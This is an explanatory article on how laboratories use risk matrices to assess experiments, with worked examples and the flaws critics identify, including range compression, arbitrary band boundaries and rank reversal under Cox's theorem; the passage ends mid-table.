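# Risk matrices in laboratory and research hazard assessment, and their known flaws

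## What is a risk matrix, and how do laboratories use one before an experiment?

A risk matrix is a grid for sorting possible harms by how much attention they need. One axis divides likelihood into a few bands, such as "rare" or "likely". The other divides severity the same way, from no injury up to death. Each cell has a risk level, usually low, medium or high, and each level normally comes with a required response. Laboratories use matrices before an experiment to decide whether the work may start, what controls it needs and who has to approve it. Matrices are appealing because the assessor only has to make two quick judgements and look up a cell, with no statistics involved.

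### The terms

A hazard is something with the potential to cause harm, such as a toxic gas, a pathogen or a centrifuge rotor at full speed. That potential is inherent, so the only way to eliminate a hazard is to remove the thing itself. Risk depends on what people do with the hazard. The American Chemical Society's *Identifying and Evaluating Hazards in Research Laboratories* (2015) uses benzene as an example. Benzene is always carcinogenic and highly flammable, but a chemist who handles a few millilitres in a working fume hood, away from heat, runs little risk. Someone filling bottles from a 55-gallon drum runs much more, because a fire would be more likely and do more damage. Sandia National Laboratories' *Risk Assessment Summary* (2013) gives the example of a shark, which is always a hazard but poses a risk only to people who go into the ocean.

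Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Likelihood is the chance that the harm happens. A benzene fire, for example, requires vapour to escape and then reach a source of ignition, so its likelihood is the chance that both happen. Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened, which for the same fire could range from a scorched glove to a destroyed laboratory.

Expected loss is the most precise way to combine them. It is the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss:

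expected loss = probability × loss

If a solvent store has a 2% chance each year of a fire that would cost $50,000, the expected loss is $1,000 a year. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, gives this calculation, probability times loss, as the simple statistical meaning of risk. Expected loss is also the usual standard for testing a matrix, on the reasonable view that a larger expected loss should not get a lower risk level.

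Residual risk is the risk that remains after controls. The World Health Organization's *Risk assessment* (2020) pairs it with initial risk, the risk of doing the work with no controls. A technician who spins tuberculosis cultures in an open centrifuge faces something close to the initial risk. Using sealed rotors, a respirator and a ventilated safety cabinet leaves a residual risk that is smaller but not zero.

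Most laboratory matrices use ordinal scales, whose numbers give only an order. If a form assigns 2 to minor injuries and 4 to life-threatening ones, a 4 is worse than a 2, but not necessarily twice as bad.

### Where the matrix came from

The US military's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882, contained no matrix when it appeared in 1969. Matrices first appeared in an appendix to the 1984 edition, and the 1993 edition added numerical cut-offs for probability, according to McAllister and Turner's *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E*, which describes the choice of those numbers as "done by committee (like a camel)". In civilian workplaces, the matrix spread with the Australian and New Zealand risk management standard AS/NZS 4360, which dates from 1995 and later became the international standard ISO 31000 (Standards Australia, *Risk management*, 2018). In a historical review, *Retrospective on the risk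 matrix, part 1*, Moseman (2024) looked for testing or a mathematical foundation behind the matrix and found neither.

### One matrix in full

In January 2010, an explosion at Texas Tech University seriously injured a chemistry graduate student. The US Chemical Safety Board investigated and concluded that existing guidance on hazard assessment suited industry but not academic laboratories. It asked the American Chemical Society to write guidance for those laboratories. The resulting 2015 guide includes a complete risk matrix in Appendix B.

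The severity axis runs from 1 to 4. For personal safety the bands are:

- 1, no risk: no injuries
- 2, minor: minor injuries
- 3, moderate: moderate to life-impacting injuries
- 4, high: life-threatening injuries from a single exposure

Parallel columns cover resources, delays to work, property damage and reputation, so an experiment can score a 4 for endangering a life or for causing the public to lose confidence in the institution.

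The probability axis runs from 0 to 4:

- 0, not present: 0%
- 1, rare: 1 to 10%
- 2, possible: 10 to 50%
- 3, likely: 50 to 90%
- 4, almost certain to certain: 90 to 100%

Zero is for materials and processes that the laboratory does not have. The table has no category for probabilities between 0% and 1%, where most serious laboratory accidents hopefully fall, so in practice laboratories rate them "rare". The table also doesn't specify whether a percentage refers to one run, one year or the life of a project.

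Two laboratories illustrate the probability and severity axes. One measures the pH of groundwater samples. It handles hundreds a day, so a spill is fairly probable, but a splash of groundwater harms nobody. The other does electroplating research with cyanide baths once a month, so the probability of an exposure is low, but the severity would be very high.

To get the risk rating, the assessor multiplies the two values:

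risk rating = severity value × probability value

| Probability | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (90–100%) | 4 Low | 8 High | 12 Critical | 16 Critical |
| 3 (50–90%) | 3 Low | 6 Medium | 9 High | 12 Critical |
| 2 (10–50%) | 2 Low | 4 Low | 6 Medium | 8 High |
| 1 (1–10%) | 1 Low | 2 Low | 3 Low | 4 Low |
| 0 (not present) | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

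Half of the sixteen working cells are low. Each level then leads to a response:

| Risk level | Ratings | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 to 4 | Acceptable. Monitor and manage. |
| Medium | 6 | Tolerable. Take corrective action and consider additional controls. |
| High | 8 to 9 | Tolerable only with strict controls, routine monitoring and oversight. |
| Critical | 12 to 16 | Intolerable. Take mitigating and corrective action and involve higher management. |

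The American Chemical Society describes the 1-to-4 values in its table as arbitrary and chosen for teaching, and it leaves each institution to set its own scales and levels. It also points out that an event that is certain to happen but injures nobody scores 4, the same as a rare exposure to something lethal. The table rates both as low risk. The Society observes that most people would not call any potentially lethal activity low risk, so it offers a second version that gives severity more weight.

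### One experiment, from form to approval

Suppose a graduate student wants to etch glass with hydrofluoric acid in a laboratory that has never used it. This acid is a convenient case because Oregon State University's *Laboratory Risk Assessment* includes it as a completed example. The likelihood ratings below are assumptions for illustration.

The student first writes down the hazard and what it could do. Hydrofluoric acid passes quickly through the skin and destroys tissue down to the bone, and the burn may not hurt or even show at first. Exposure can lead to long-term scarring, a hospital stay or death, which is a severity of 4 on the American Chemical Society's scale.

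The student next estimates the likelihood with no controls in place. An inexperienced person handling this acid without protection might well get some on their skin, so suppose the student chooses "possible", which scores 2. The rating is 4 × 2 = 8, which is high.

Then come the controls, and the first one to consider is not using the acid at all. If no substitute will do, Oregon State's list includes:

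- working only in a fume hood
- double gloves, a chemical-resistant coat and a face shield
- warning signs and training
- no working alone or after hours
- an exposure kit with calcium gluconate, the standard first-aid treatment

The student then rates the experiment again to find the residual risk. The severity stays at 4 because acid that gets past the gloves is just as harmful. The calcium gluconate arguably lowers the severity a little, but the form doesn't account for this. The likelihood falls to 1 ("rare"). The new rating is 4 × 1 = 4, which is low, so the expected response is to monitor and manage.

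In Oregon State University's example, the risk drops from high only to medium. The form records these two risk levels but not the ratings behind them. If the severity is still high, only a low likelihood gives a medium risk on that grid, so the assessor presumably chose the same final ratings as our student. The same acid, with the same controls and ratings, is therefore a low risk on one grid and a medium risk on the other.

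The final step is approval. The National Research Council's *Prudent Practices in the Laboratory* (2011), a standard American reference, gives primary responsibility for the assessment to the person performing the experiment, and the supervisor checks and authorizes it. The experimenter usually knows the procedure best, but may rate the risks too low because they want to get started.

Some universities use the result to decide whether an experiment may begin. Drexel University's *Process Risk Assessment* uses a matrix with three bands on each axis and multiplies the two values, giving scores from 1 to 9. A score below 3 is low, 3 or 4 is medium, and anything above 4 is high. A high-risk experiment may not begin until controls have reduced the risk to medium. Personal protective equipment cannot be the only control, so the laboratory must also consider elimination, substitution and engineering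 measures such as ventilation. The head of the laboratory or a supervisor approves the form and sends it to the university's safety office, which must give final approval before work starts.

At Drexel, the etching experiment initially scores 3 × 2 = 6, which is too high for it to go ahead. Once the likelihood is down to "unlikely", the score falls to 3 × 1 = 3, which is medium, and the experiment can proceed under supervision while the laboratory keeps looking for ways to reduce the risk. Anything that could kill someone has a severity of 3, so potentially fatal work can start only if the assessor rates an accident "unlikely".

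Drexel University defines likelihood mainly by past incidents. An event is unlikely if it has not occurred in this laboratory or a similar one and is not documented in the literature or any safety bulletin. It is possible if it has occurred and been documented. Taken literally, this would permanently keep our student out of the laboratory, because hydrofluoric acid burns are well documented and adding a fume hood doesn't change that. Assessors presumably read "the event" as an accident with the controls in place, which is sensible, but that condition is not in the definition.

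### Other laboratories, other grids

Many university forms don't use numbers. The University of Maryland, Baltimore County's *Research Safety Risk Assessment Tool* has low, medium and high levels on each axis, all defined in words. It calls for a new assessment for each new potentially hazardous experiment. Its matrix and most of its text are identical to Oregon State's, so universities seem to copy these forms from one another.

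The two forms define likelihood partly by how urgently action is needed. Low likelihood means "nearly unlikely to happen in the near future and no immediate action is needed", and the definition of high likelihood includes the need for an immediate action plan. But assessors are supposed to use the matrix to decide how much action an experiment needs, so anyone who follows these definitions has to know the answer before choosing a band. Both universities also instruct assessors that the final risk level should be lower than the initial one. This is a reasonable goal for the controls, but as an instruction to assessors it could encourage them to lower the rating even when the controls don't justify it.

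The World Health Organization's risk matrix for biological laboratories has five bands on each axis. Likelihood runs from "rare" (almost impossible) to "almost certain", and severity runs from a trivial incident to a potential fatality, permanent disability or serious environmental damage. The resulting risk levels range from very low to very high. Likelihood here means the chance of an exposure or a release, and severity covers what happens afterwards. The American Chemical Society's glossary defines likelihood more broadly, as the chance of the complete sequence of events ending in harm. A needle-stick injury is more probable than a needle-stick injury followed by an infection, so an assessor could put the two in different likelihood bands.

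WHO also provides worked examples, and these show that the procedure matters as much as the organism. Take a microbe that spreads through the air and infects at a low dose:

- Preparing smears of sputum for the microscope is low risk, because the volumes are small and heat partly inactivates the sample.
- Spinning small liquid cultures of such a microbe is medium risk, because the concentration is high and the centrifuge may produce an aerosol.
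- Growing drug-resistant strains in large volumes is high risk, because an aerosol is likely and the available medicines do not work.

Basic good practice is enough for the first. The other two need additional measures, such as safety cabinets or a separate area of the laboratory. Work starts once the institution has accepted the residual risk. WHO suggests that a low or very low risk might be acceptable, but it leaves the decision to each institution and its leadership. It also allows them to use a quantitative method instead of the matrix.

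Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, uses a four-by-four grid for biological work:

| Likelihood | Negligible | Marginal | Critical | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Low/moderate | High | Very high | Extreme |
| Occasional | Low | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Remote | Very low | Low | Moderate | High |
| Improbable | Very low | Very low | Low | Moderate |

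"Catastrophic" here means a disease that kills or permanently disables in most cases, spreads easily, and has little or no effective treatment. "Improbable" means the event may occur, but only in rare and exceptional circumstances.

Matrix designs differ in how they rate the bottom right-hand corner, where the worst outcome meets the lowest likelihood. Sandia rates it moderate, Drexel, Oregon State and UMBC rate it medium, and it is low in the American Chemical Society's first table. Each institution chose how much weight to give a remote chance of disaster, and none derived its rating from accident data, at least in the documents that set out the grids.

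Sandia National Laboratories says unusually clearly that such choices are value judgements. It separates risk characterization, measuring the likelihood and consequences, from risk evaluation, deciding whether the result is acceptable. Evaluation depends on the people who own the risk, including laboratory workers, managers, regulators and the public, so two groups can agree on the measurement but disagree about whether to go ahead. A matrix with "not acceptable" printed next to a score merges the two steps, because somebody has already made the value judgement for every experiment that receives that score.

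### What the law requires

All this variety is legal, at least for chemical work in the United States, because federal law does not prescribe a scoring method. The relevant rule is OSHA's *Occupational exposure to hazardous chemicals in laboratories*, which the federal workplace-safety agency issued in 1990 and last amended in 2012. It obliges employers to write and carry out a Chemical Hygiene Plan. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), that plan has to include, among other things:

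- the criteria that the employer will use to choose control measures, with particular attention to extremely hazardous chemicals
- the circumstances in which an operation needs prior approval
- additional protection for work with carcinogens, reproductive toxins and acutely toxic substances

The employer also has to review the plan at least once a year. These provisions contain no matrix, likelihood bands or scores. A laboratory can use a matrix to supply the criteria and decide which operations need approval, but a written list of chemicals and procedures would also work. The rule has an appendix of guidance on writing the plan, but OSHA states that the appendices create no additional obligations. So an institution can choose whether its laboratories use a matrix, and it can change the one they use.

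### Why a new experiment is hard to rate

Risk matrices were developed for weapons systems and workplaces where people repeat the same tasks. Ouédraogo, Groso and Meyer (2011), in *Risk analysis in research environment*, explain why research is different. Staff turn over quickly and research programmes change direction. Equipment is often still under development, processes are poorly described and accident statistics are hard to get. They conclude that the available techniques, designed for industry, are poorly suited to assessing risk in research. Their own method adds factors to severity and probability, including how easily people can detect a problem and conditions specific to research.

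The shortage of statistics is a serious problem because a laboratory needs many accident-free runs to show that an accident is unlikely. Suppose it wants to place an accident in the American Chemical Society's "rare" band, which it reads as a chance of less than 10% per run. If the true chance were 10%, the probability of completing *n* runs without an accident would be 0.9ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 29. The laboratory therefore needs 29 accident-free runs to rule out a chance of 10% or more with 95% confidence, and 299 to rule out a chance of 1% or more.

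The groundwater laboratory runs hundreds of samples a day, so it could have the first figure by mid-morning and the second within a day or two. The cyanide laboratory uses its bath monthly, so it would need almost two and a half years for the first and about twenty-five years for the second. An experiment that nobody has done before has zero runs, so whoever fills in the form has to rate it from analogy, chemistry and their own experience. This is one reason different assessors can give the same experiment different ratings.

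Even these numbers are optimistic, because they are calculated as if every run were the same. In a research laboratory, students change the solvent, double the batch, or graduate and hand the procedure to newcomers, which makes earlier runs less useful for predicting the next one. The American Chemical Society's guide has a chapter on recognizing such changes, and WHO recommends reviewing the assessment whenever the equipment, procedures or staff change.

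Near misses and partial experience with similar work can fill some of the gap. But relying on past incidents can also lead researchers to mistake a lack of data for evidence of safety. Drexel's criteria for calling an event unlikely include that it has not happened in a similar laboratory and that nobody has documented it. A reaction that nobody has run automatically meets both criteria.

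## How does sorting risks into bands lose information?

On the American Chemical Society's scale, a 2% and a 9% chance of an accident are both "rare". The completed form looks the same for both, so a safety officer who reads it later can't tell which the assessor meant. Any sorting loses some detail like this, but a matrix loses more than people tend to expect because it sorts twice and the two losses multiply.

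### The arithmetic of one cell

Suppose a likelihood band runs from *p* up to *a* times *p*, and a severity band runs from *L* up to *b* times *L*. The smallest expected loss in that cell is *p* × *L*, and the largest is *ap* × *bL*. So:

largest expected loss ÷ smallest expected loss = *a* × *b*

A cell in a risk matrix might cover likelihoods of 1 to 10% and losses of $10,000 to $100,000. The smallest risk in that cell has an expected loss of $100 (1% of $10,000), and the largest has an expected loss of $10,000 (10% of $100,000). Both get the same rating, even though one is a hundred times the other. Cox (2008) calls this range compression in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*

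The UK Ministry of Defence, in *Safety Risk Matrices*, describes tenfold bands as typical for matrices with numerical axes, calculates the same factor of 100, and calls the matrix a coarse tool.

A risk level usually covers several cells, so it can span a wider range of risks than a single cell does. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, used Canadian data to rate twelve infections that people can catch from donated blood. They multiplied each infection's frequency among donors by a severity value from 10 to 100,000. Bacterial contamination scored about 0.003, and TT virus, which is mild but very common, scored 3. Both were rated "low", although the second score is roughly a thousand times the first.

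If the top severity band has no upper limit, then *b* has no limit and neither does the range of the cell. *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, 2014) gives an example from oil drilling. The top band on its matrix, "catastrophic", covers any loss above $20 million. BP's losses from the Macondo blowout were on the scale of $50 billion, and they would go in the same band as a loss just over $20 million, which is about 2,500 times smaller. At a probability of 5%, the expected losses are about $2.5 billion and $1 million.

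Other matrices have the same problem. Thomas and colleagues reviewed 30 petroleum engineering papers that recommended matrices, and all the matrices left the top consequence band with no upper limit. On the American Chemical Society's laboratory scale, the highest severity band would cover the poisoning of one student or of everyone in a building. An article published by Wolters Kluwer criticizes an example severity table from the UN's civil aviation agency because one or two deaths can only go in the same band as mass casualties.

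Scores can make the gap look even smaller. In the drilling example, a blowout costs about four times as much as a loss of well control ($50 million versus $12.5 million), but its severity score is only 20% higher (6 versus 5).

### How many pairs can a matrix put in order?

Range compression matters because hazards often don't end up in clearly different levels. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of hazard pairs picked at random, for example less than 10%.

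The simplest case shows where a number like that comes from. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post that explains the paper, uses a two-by-two grid. It makes two assumptions about the hazards:

- Probability and severity, each on a scale from 0 to 1, are uniformly distributed, so every value is equally common.
- They are independent, so knowing how severe a hazard is tells you nothing about how probable it is.

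Suppose a risk matrix has four cells, one low, two medium and one high, and each contains a quarter of the hazards. Expected losses in the medium cells overlap with those in both the low and high cells, so the levels of two hazards guarantee their order only when one is low and the other is high. The chance of drawing such a pair at random is 2 × ¼ × ¼, or 12.5%. If both hazards have the same level, an assessor who ranks them by level alone can do no better than a random guess.

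The same calculation works for larger grids. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, reproduces colourings that satisfy Cox's consistency conditions, which among other things keep every high-rated risk above every low-rated one. Under the same two assumptions, they give:

| Grid | Low cells | Medium cells | High cells | Pairs with a guaranteed order | Pairs with the same level |
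|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| 3 × 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 12% | 43% |
| 4 × 4 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 22% | 35% |
| 5 × 5 | 17 | 5 | 3 | 16% | 52% |

These figures are all somewhat above 10%, so Cox's figure is better treated as an example than as a fixed value. Matrices in actual use may well do worse than those in the table, because every paper Thomas and colleagues reviewed broke at least one of Cox's conditions.

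However, a guarantee is a strict test. A medium risk is usually bigger than a low one, though not always. On the two-by-two grid, someone who trusted the levels and tossed a coin for ties would put about 76% of pairs in the right order, well above the 50% they would get from the coin alone.

All of these numbers depend on the two assumptions, and real hazards are unlikely to satisfy either. Frequent laboratory accidents tend to be mild, partly because people act to stop frequent lethal ones. In the extreme case where probability and severity always add up to 1, the two-by-two grid rates every hazard medium, although their expected losses range from nearly 0 to 0.25. For the twelve blood infections, frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation of −0.81, and none of the infections was rated "high". The infections rated medium did have larger calculated risks than those rated low.

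Assessors also bunch hazards together by avoiding the ends of a scale. In the six papers Thomas and colleagues found with enough data to check, 83% of the probability scores and 52% of the consequence scores were away from the ends. If assessors never used the end bands on the five-by-five grid above, only six low cells and three medium cells would remain, and the ratings would not guarantee the order of any pair of hazards.

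A matrix can also perform better than these assumptions imply. If half of a laboratory's hazards were rare and trivial and the other half frequent and severe, the matrix would correctly rank every pair with one hazard from each group, which is half of all pairs. But the laboratory would have little need for a matrix to tell the two groups apart.

### What happens to the assessor's doubt

Suppose a student who has never run a reaction before thinks the chance of an accident is somewhere between 5% and 60%. That range covers three of the American Chemical Society's bands (rare, possible and likely), but the form has room for only one. If the accident could kill someone, the three bands give ratings of 4 (low), 8 (high) and 12 (critical). The student will probably compromise on "possible" and write down 8.

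A colleague with good records, who knows that the chance is close to 20%, also writes down 8. The student should find out more, perhaps by trying the reaction at a much smaller scale, while the colleague already knows enough to start improving the controls. A reader couldn't tell this from their forms, which show the same score. The band also turns the colleague's estimate of about 20% into "10 to 50%". Krisper points out that precise knowledge is lost in this way because the width of the band replaces the assessor's own range.

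Rating severity loses information even when the assessor knows the hazard well. A fire can do anything from no harm to killing several people, and the Ministry of Defence acknowledges that it can be hard to decide which combination of likelihood and consequence to plot. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) uses earthquake damage as an example. Geologists can model how often earthquakes happen and how strong they are, and engineers can model the damage. A simulation then gives the full spread of possible costs over 20 years, but an expert using a matrix has to reduce that spread to one cell.

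The Ministry suggests drawing uncertain estimates with error bars instead of as single points. The bars show the uncertainty, but if one extends from the low band into the high band, somebody still has to decide which end determines the approval.

### A small change at a boundary

The hydrofluoric acid experiment shows how sharp the edges of a band can be. If the student puts the chance of an exposure at 9%, the risk is low, and at 11% it is high. It skips medium completely, because no probability score would give a potentially lethal accident a rating of 6. Yet going from 11% to 49% more than quadruples the expected loss and changes nothing on the form. (At exactly 10% the student can take their pick, since the published bands overlap there.)

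No one can tell a 9% likelihood from an 11% likelihood for a new experiment, so near a boundary between bands, the risk level depends largely on which way the assessor happened to round.

Krisper describes how car manufacturers rate hazards under the safety standard ISO 26262. One exposure class covers situations that most drivers meet "a few times a year", and the next covers those that an average driver meets once a month or more. It isn't clear which class a situation met six times a year belongs in. Moving down one class can lower the safety requirement from the strictest grade to the next one, which according to Krisper halves the development effort.

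The boundaries are also somewhat arbitrary, and moving one can change the results without anyone changing an estimate. Thomas and colleagues tested this on three drilling risks by making each probability band a fixed multiple of the one below it. Loss of well control ranked first of the three with a multiple of 2.15, but last with 2.20. The change raised one boundary from 9.9% to 10.6%, which moved loss of well control, with an estimated probability of 10%, into a lower band.

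Boundaries also affect what people do about a risk. The Winton Centre, a risk communication group at the University of Cambridge, found that people were biased towards moving risks from one colour of cell to another, and that highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias. In the acid experiment, a control that cut the chance of exposure from 49% to 11% would leave the risk high, while one that cut it from 11% to 9% would make the risk low. Someone who followed the colours would choose the second control, even though the first prevents far more injuries.

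### Why more bands and colours help less than expected

A finer grid loses less information, but it needs more cells. Splitting every tenfold band in two quadruples the number of cells and makes each new band span a factor of about 3.2, so the expected losses within a cell differ by up to a factor of 10 instead of 100.

Narrower bands preserve more information but require a much larger matrix. To keep expected losses within a factor of two in every cell, each band can span only a factor of about 1.4. A likelihood axis from 1% to 100% would then need 14 bands, and a severity axis from $1,000 to $10 million would need 27. The matrix would have 378 cells, and the assessor would have to distinguish a 10% chance from a 14% one. An assessor who can do that could record the number directly instead of using bands. If the top severity band has no upper limit, adding bands below it doesn't give it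 one.

Nicholls and Carroll (2017), in *Is there value in a 'one size fits all' approach*, warn that extra categories can give a false impression of accuracy, while too few produce ties. *A review of qualitative risk assessment in animal health* likewise notes that more levels improve the resolution but can reduce confidence in the final estimate when data are limited. When bands are narrower, an uncertain estimate will also span more of them and is more likely to fall near a boundary.

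Adding bands doesn't guarantee better sorting. In the table above, the five-by-five grid has more ties than the four-by-four and fewer pairs with a guaranteed order, because it still has only three risk levels and 17 of its 25 cells are rated low.

Adding colours doesn't stop the cells' ranges from overlapping. The cell from earlier contains expected losses from $100 to $10,000, and the cell one likelihood band up contains losses from $1,000 to $100,000. Different colours would rank one cell above the other, but a risk with an expected loss of $5,000 could still be in either.

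### Is a rough sort good enough?

Defenders of the matrix can reply that it is meant to separate clearly trivial risks from the rest, not to measure them, so that people spend their time on the hazards that need it. The Ministry of Defence recommends the matrix for this coarse sift early in a project, followed by more detailed analysis where appropriate. Nicholls and Carroll add that ties between risks matter less at the extremes. If two risks are both broadly acceptable, neither needs further measures, and if both are intolerable, both need them. Ties cause problems in the middle, where somebody has to decide which of twenty medium risks to tackle first.

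This defence answers much of the complaint about resolution, because a screen doesn't need to rank every pair of risks. It does need the low level to contain only risks that people can safely ignore, so the number to check is the largest expected loss that could be rated low.

By that standard, the American Chemical Society's first table fails. Its low level includes rare lethal accidents, however many people they might kill, so it sets no limit on what could be rated low. Sandia's grid has no low cells in its catastrophic column, so at least the worst outcomes can't be rated low. The Ministry of Defence says that a matrix should not be the only technique used for complex or high-consequence issues, though it can identify them for closer study.

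A screen also fails if nearly everything gets the same level. If a laboratory rates all its experiments medium, it can't use the ratings to tell which are riskier.

An assessor can also understate a risk by listing one safety issue as two or more accidents that each appear less risky, which the Ministry calls "accident splitting". Suppose a reaction has a 6% chance of a lethal fire and a separate 6% chance of a lethal gas release. As a single entry, the chance of a lethal accident is about 12%, so the rating is 8 and the risk is high. If the assessor lists them separately, each accident is rare, rates 4 and counts as low risk, so both pass the screen even though the reaction is no less dangerous.

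## When does a matrix rank a smaller risk above a larger one?

A matrix can give the smaller of two risks the higher level, an error usually called rank reversal. This is worse than giving two very different risks the same level, because a safety officer can see a tie and look more closely, while a reversal looks like any other result.

### Two fuel leaks

Krisper retells an example of Cox's that compares two fuel leaks. One is a drip that loses an ounce of fuel five times an hour. The other is a spill that loses ten pounds once a week. Over a week, the drip adds up to:

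1 ounce × 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces = 52.5 pounds

The drip therefore loses more than five times as much fuel as the spill. To rate the two leaks, Krisper uses an example matrix from the Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1993), the edition of the military standard known as MIL-STD-882C:

| Severity | Improbable | Remote | Occasional | Probable | Frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
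| Negligible | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Marginal | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Critical | Low | Medium | High | High | High |
| Catastrophic | Medium | High | High | High | High |

Both leaks are arguably "frequent". A one-ounce drip does negligible damage, so it is a medium risk. A ten-pound fuel spill does marginal or even critical damage, so it is a high risk. Under the standard, a program executive officer can accept a medium risk, but a high risk must go to the service acquisition executive. The spill therefore goes to the more senior official, even though it is the smaller leak overall.

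The reversal happens because the top frequency band has no upper limit. The drip happens 840 times as often as the spill, but both are in that band, so they get the same frequency rating. The spill is rated higher overall because it is 160 times as large as a single drip.

The American Chemical Society's laboratory table can produce the same error because its top severity band covers both one death and ten. The table rates a 9% chance of killing ten people as low and an 11% chance of killing one person as high, even though the expected loss is 0.9 deaths in the first case and 0.11 in the second.

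A matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one if the largest expected loss in one cell exceeds the smallest expected loss in another cell with a higher risk level.

### Cox's three conditions

Cox asked which colourings of a grid would at least keep the extremes apart. Eight to Late explains the answer for a grid where probability *p* and severity *s* both run from 0 to 1 and the expected loss is *Q* = *p* × *s*. Cox sets three conditions:

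- **Weak consistency:** every high risk has a larger expected loss than every low risk. In symbols, *Q*(high) > *Q*(low) for any point in a high cell and any point in a low one, apart from ties at the edges.
- **Betweenness:** a small increase can't take a risk straight from low to high. Any line that rises in both *p* and *s* from a low cell to a high cell has to cross a cell of some other level on the way.
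- **Consistent colouring:** risks with equal expected losses should get the same level. No grid can fully achieve this, so Cox requires it only at the extremes. If a cell shares expected losses with high cells but not with low ones, it is high, and the reverse makes it low. A cell that shares losses with both is medium, as is one that has to separate high from low.

The proof uses curves of equal expected loss. The points with an expected loss of *Q* form the curve *p* = *Q*/*s*, which slopes downwards from left to right. The borders between cells are horizontal or vertical, so a curve can cross a border but cannot run along it.

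If a low cell and a high cell share a border, part of the low cell lies above the curve of equal risk through the middle of that border, and part of the high cell lies below it. Some risks rated low are therefore larger than some rated high. Weak consistency requires every risk in a high cell to be larger than every risk in a low cell, so a matrix that satisfies it cannot have low and high cells that share a border.

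The curve for a very small expected loss passes through every cell in the left column and the bottom row, including the low cell in the bottom left-hand corner. If any of those cells were rated high, it would contain risks smaller than some of those rated low. Cox's theorem goes further and states that every cell in the left column and bottom row must be low, and that no cell in the second column or second row can be high.

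On a three-by-three grid with evenly spaced axes, that leaves one colouring. The numbers are the expected losses in each cell, in ninths:

| Probability | Severity 0 to ⅓ | Severity ⅓ to ⅔ | Severity ⅔ to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⅔ to 1 | 0–3 Low | 2–6 Medium | 4–9 High |
| ⅓ to ⅔ | 0–2 Low | 1–4 Medium | 2–6 Medium |
| 0 to ⅓ | 0–1 Low | 0–2 Low | 0–3 Low |

The largest low risk is 3/9 and the smallest high risk is 4/9, so the two levels never overlap. The middle cell can't be low, because it touches the high cell at a corner and a risk could pass straight from low to high. In a two-by-two grid, the low and high cells always touch at the centre, so the two-by-two grid used earlier to count pairs fails betweenness, although it does keep high risks above low ones.

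Larger grids leave more freedom. For a four-by-four grid, Eight to Late gives a single permitted colouring, with the four top right-hand cells high. But the conditions as the blog words them also allow a more lenient one, in which only the corner cell is high. The same arithmetic gives at least two colourings for a five-by-five grid:

| Grid | Low cells | Medium cells | High cells | Largest low risk | Smallest high risk |
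|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 4 × 4, stricter | 7 | 5 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 × 4, more lenient | 12 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 5 × 5, stricter | 10 | 7 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 5 × 5, more lenient | 17 | 5 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

In the stricter five-by-five colouring, the high cells are the three-by-three block at the top right, except for the block's bottom-left cell. In the more lenient one, only the top-right corner cell and the cells directly to its left and below it are high.

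None of these colourings prevents reversals that involve the medium level. On the three-by-three grid, a risk with a severity of 0.3 and a probability of 0.9 is rated low, with an expected loss of 0.27. A risk with a severity of 0.35 and a probability of 0.4 is rated medium, although its expected loss is only 0.14.

### Do laboratory matrices pass?

If the axes are evenly spaced, Drexel University's three-by-three matrix barely meets weak consistency, because the largest low risk and the smallest high risk are both 2/9.

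Drexel's matrix fails betweenness, however, because a small increase can move a risk straight from low to high. The low cell with a severity of 1 and a likelihood of 2 touches the high cell with a severity of 2 and a likelihood of 3. A risk with a severity of 0.32 and a probability of 0.65 is low. If the severity rises to 0.35 and the probability to 0.68, the expected loss grows by about 14%, but the risk becomes high and the experiment can no longer go ahead.

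Drexel also rates the top left-hand and bottom right-hand corners medium, where Cox's theorem requires low. This makes larger reversals possible. A hazard with a severity of 0.9 and a probability of 0.02 has a risk of 0.018 and is rated medium, while one with a severity of 0.3 and a probability of 0.6 has a risk of 0.18, ten times as large, and is rated low.

The Department of Defense's example matrix fails betweenness in three places. For example, a risk rated "improbable" and "critical" is low, but moving one step up on both axes makes it high. The decision then goes from the program manager to the service acquisition executive, skipping the official between them. According to a summary from the Society of Petroleum Engineers, some matrices in the petroleum industry had red cells that were less risky than some of their yellow cells.

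The American Chemical Society's first table does better. It meets both weak consistency and betweenness if "critical" is the top level and the severity bands are evenly spaced. Its left column and bottom row are entirely low, as the theorem requires. But the bottom row includes rare lethal accidents, so the low ratings that help the table pass Cox's test also make it a poor screen, as noted earlier.

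The table passes only because it assumes that the severity bands are evenly spaced. This makes the worst outcome four times as bad as the top of the mildest band, but hardly anyone thinks a death is only four times as bad as a trivial injury. Suppose a death is as bad as 100 moderate injuries. The table then rates a 9% chance of a death, equivalent to nine moderate injuries, as low, and a 95% chance of one moderate injury, equivalent to 0.95, as critical.

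### When the likelier harms are the milder ones

The most serious criticism of matrices is Cox's argument that they can be worse than guessing for hazards whose frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that the more frequent harms tend to be less severe.

Take a two-by-two grid with both axes running from 0 to 1 and split at 0.5. A risk is low if both values are below 0.5, high if both are above it, and medium otherwise. Now suppose that every hazard satisfies *p* = 0.75 − *s*:

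| Severity | Probability | Expected loss | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.035 | Medium |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.110 | Medium |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.140 | Low |
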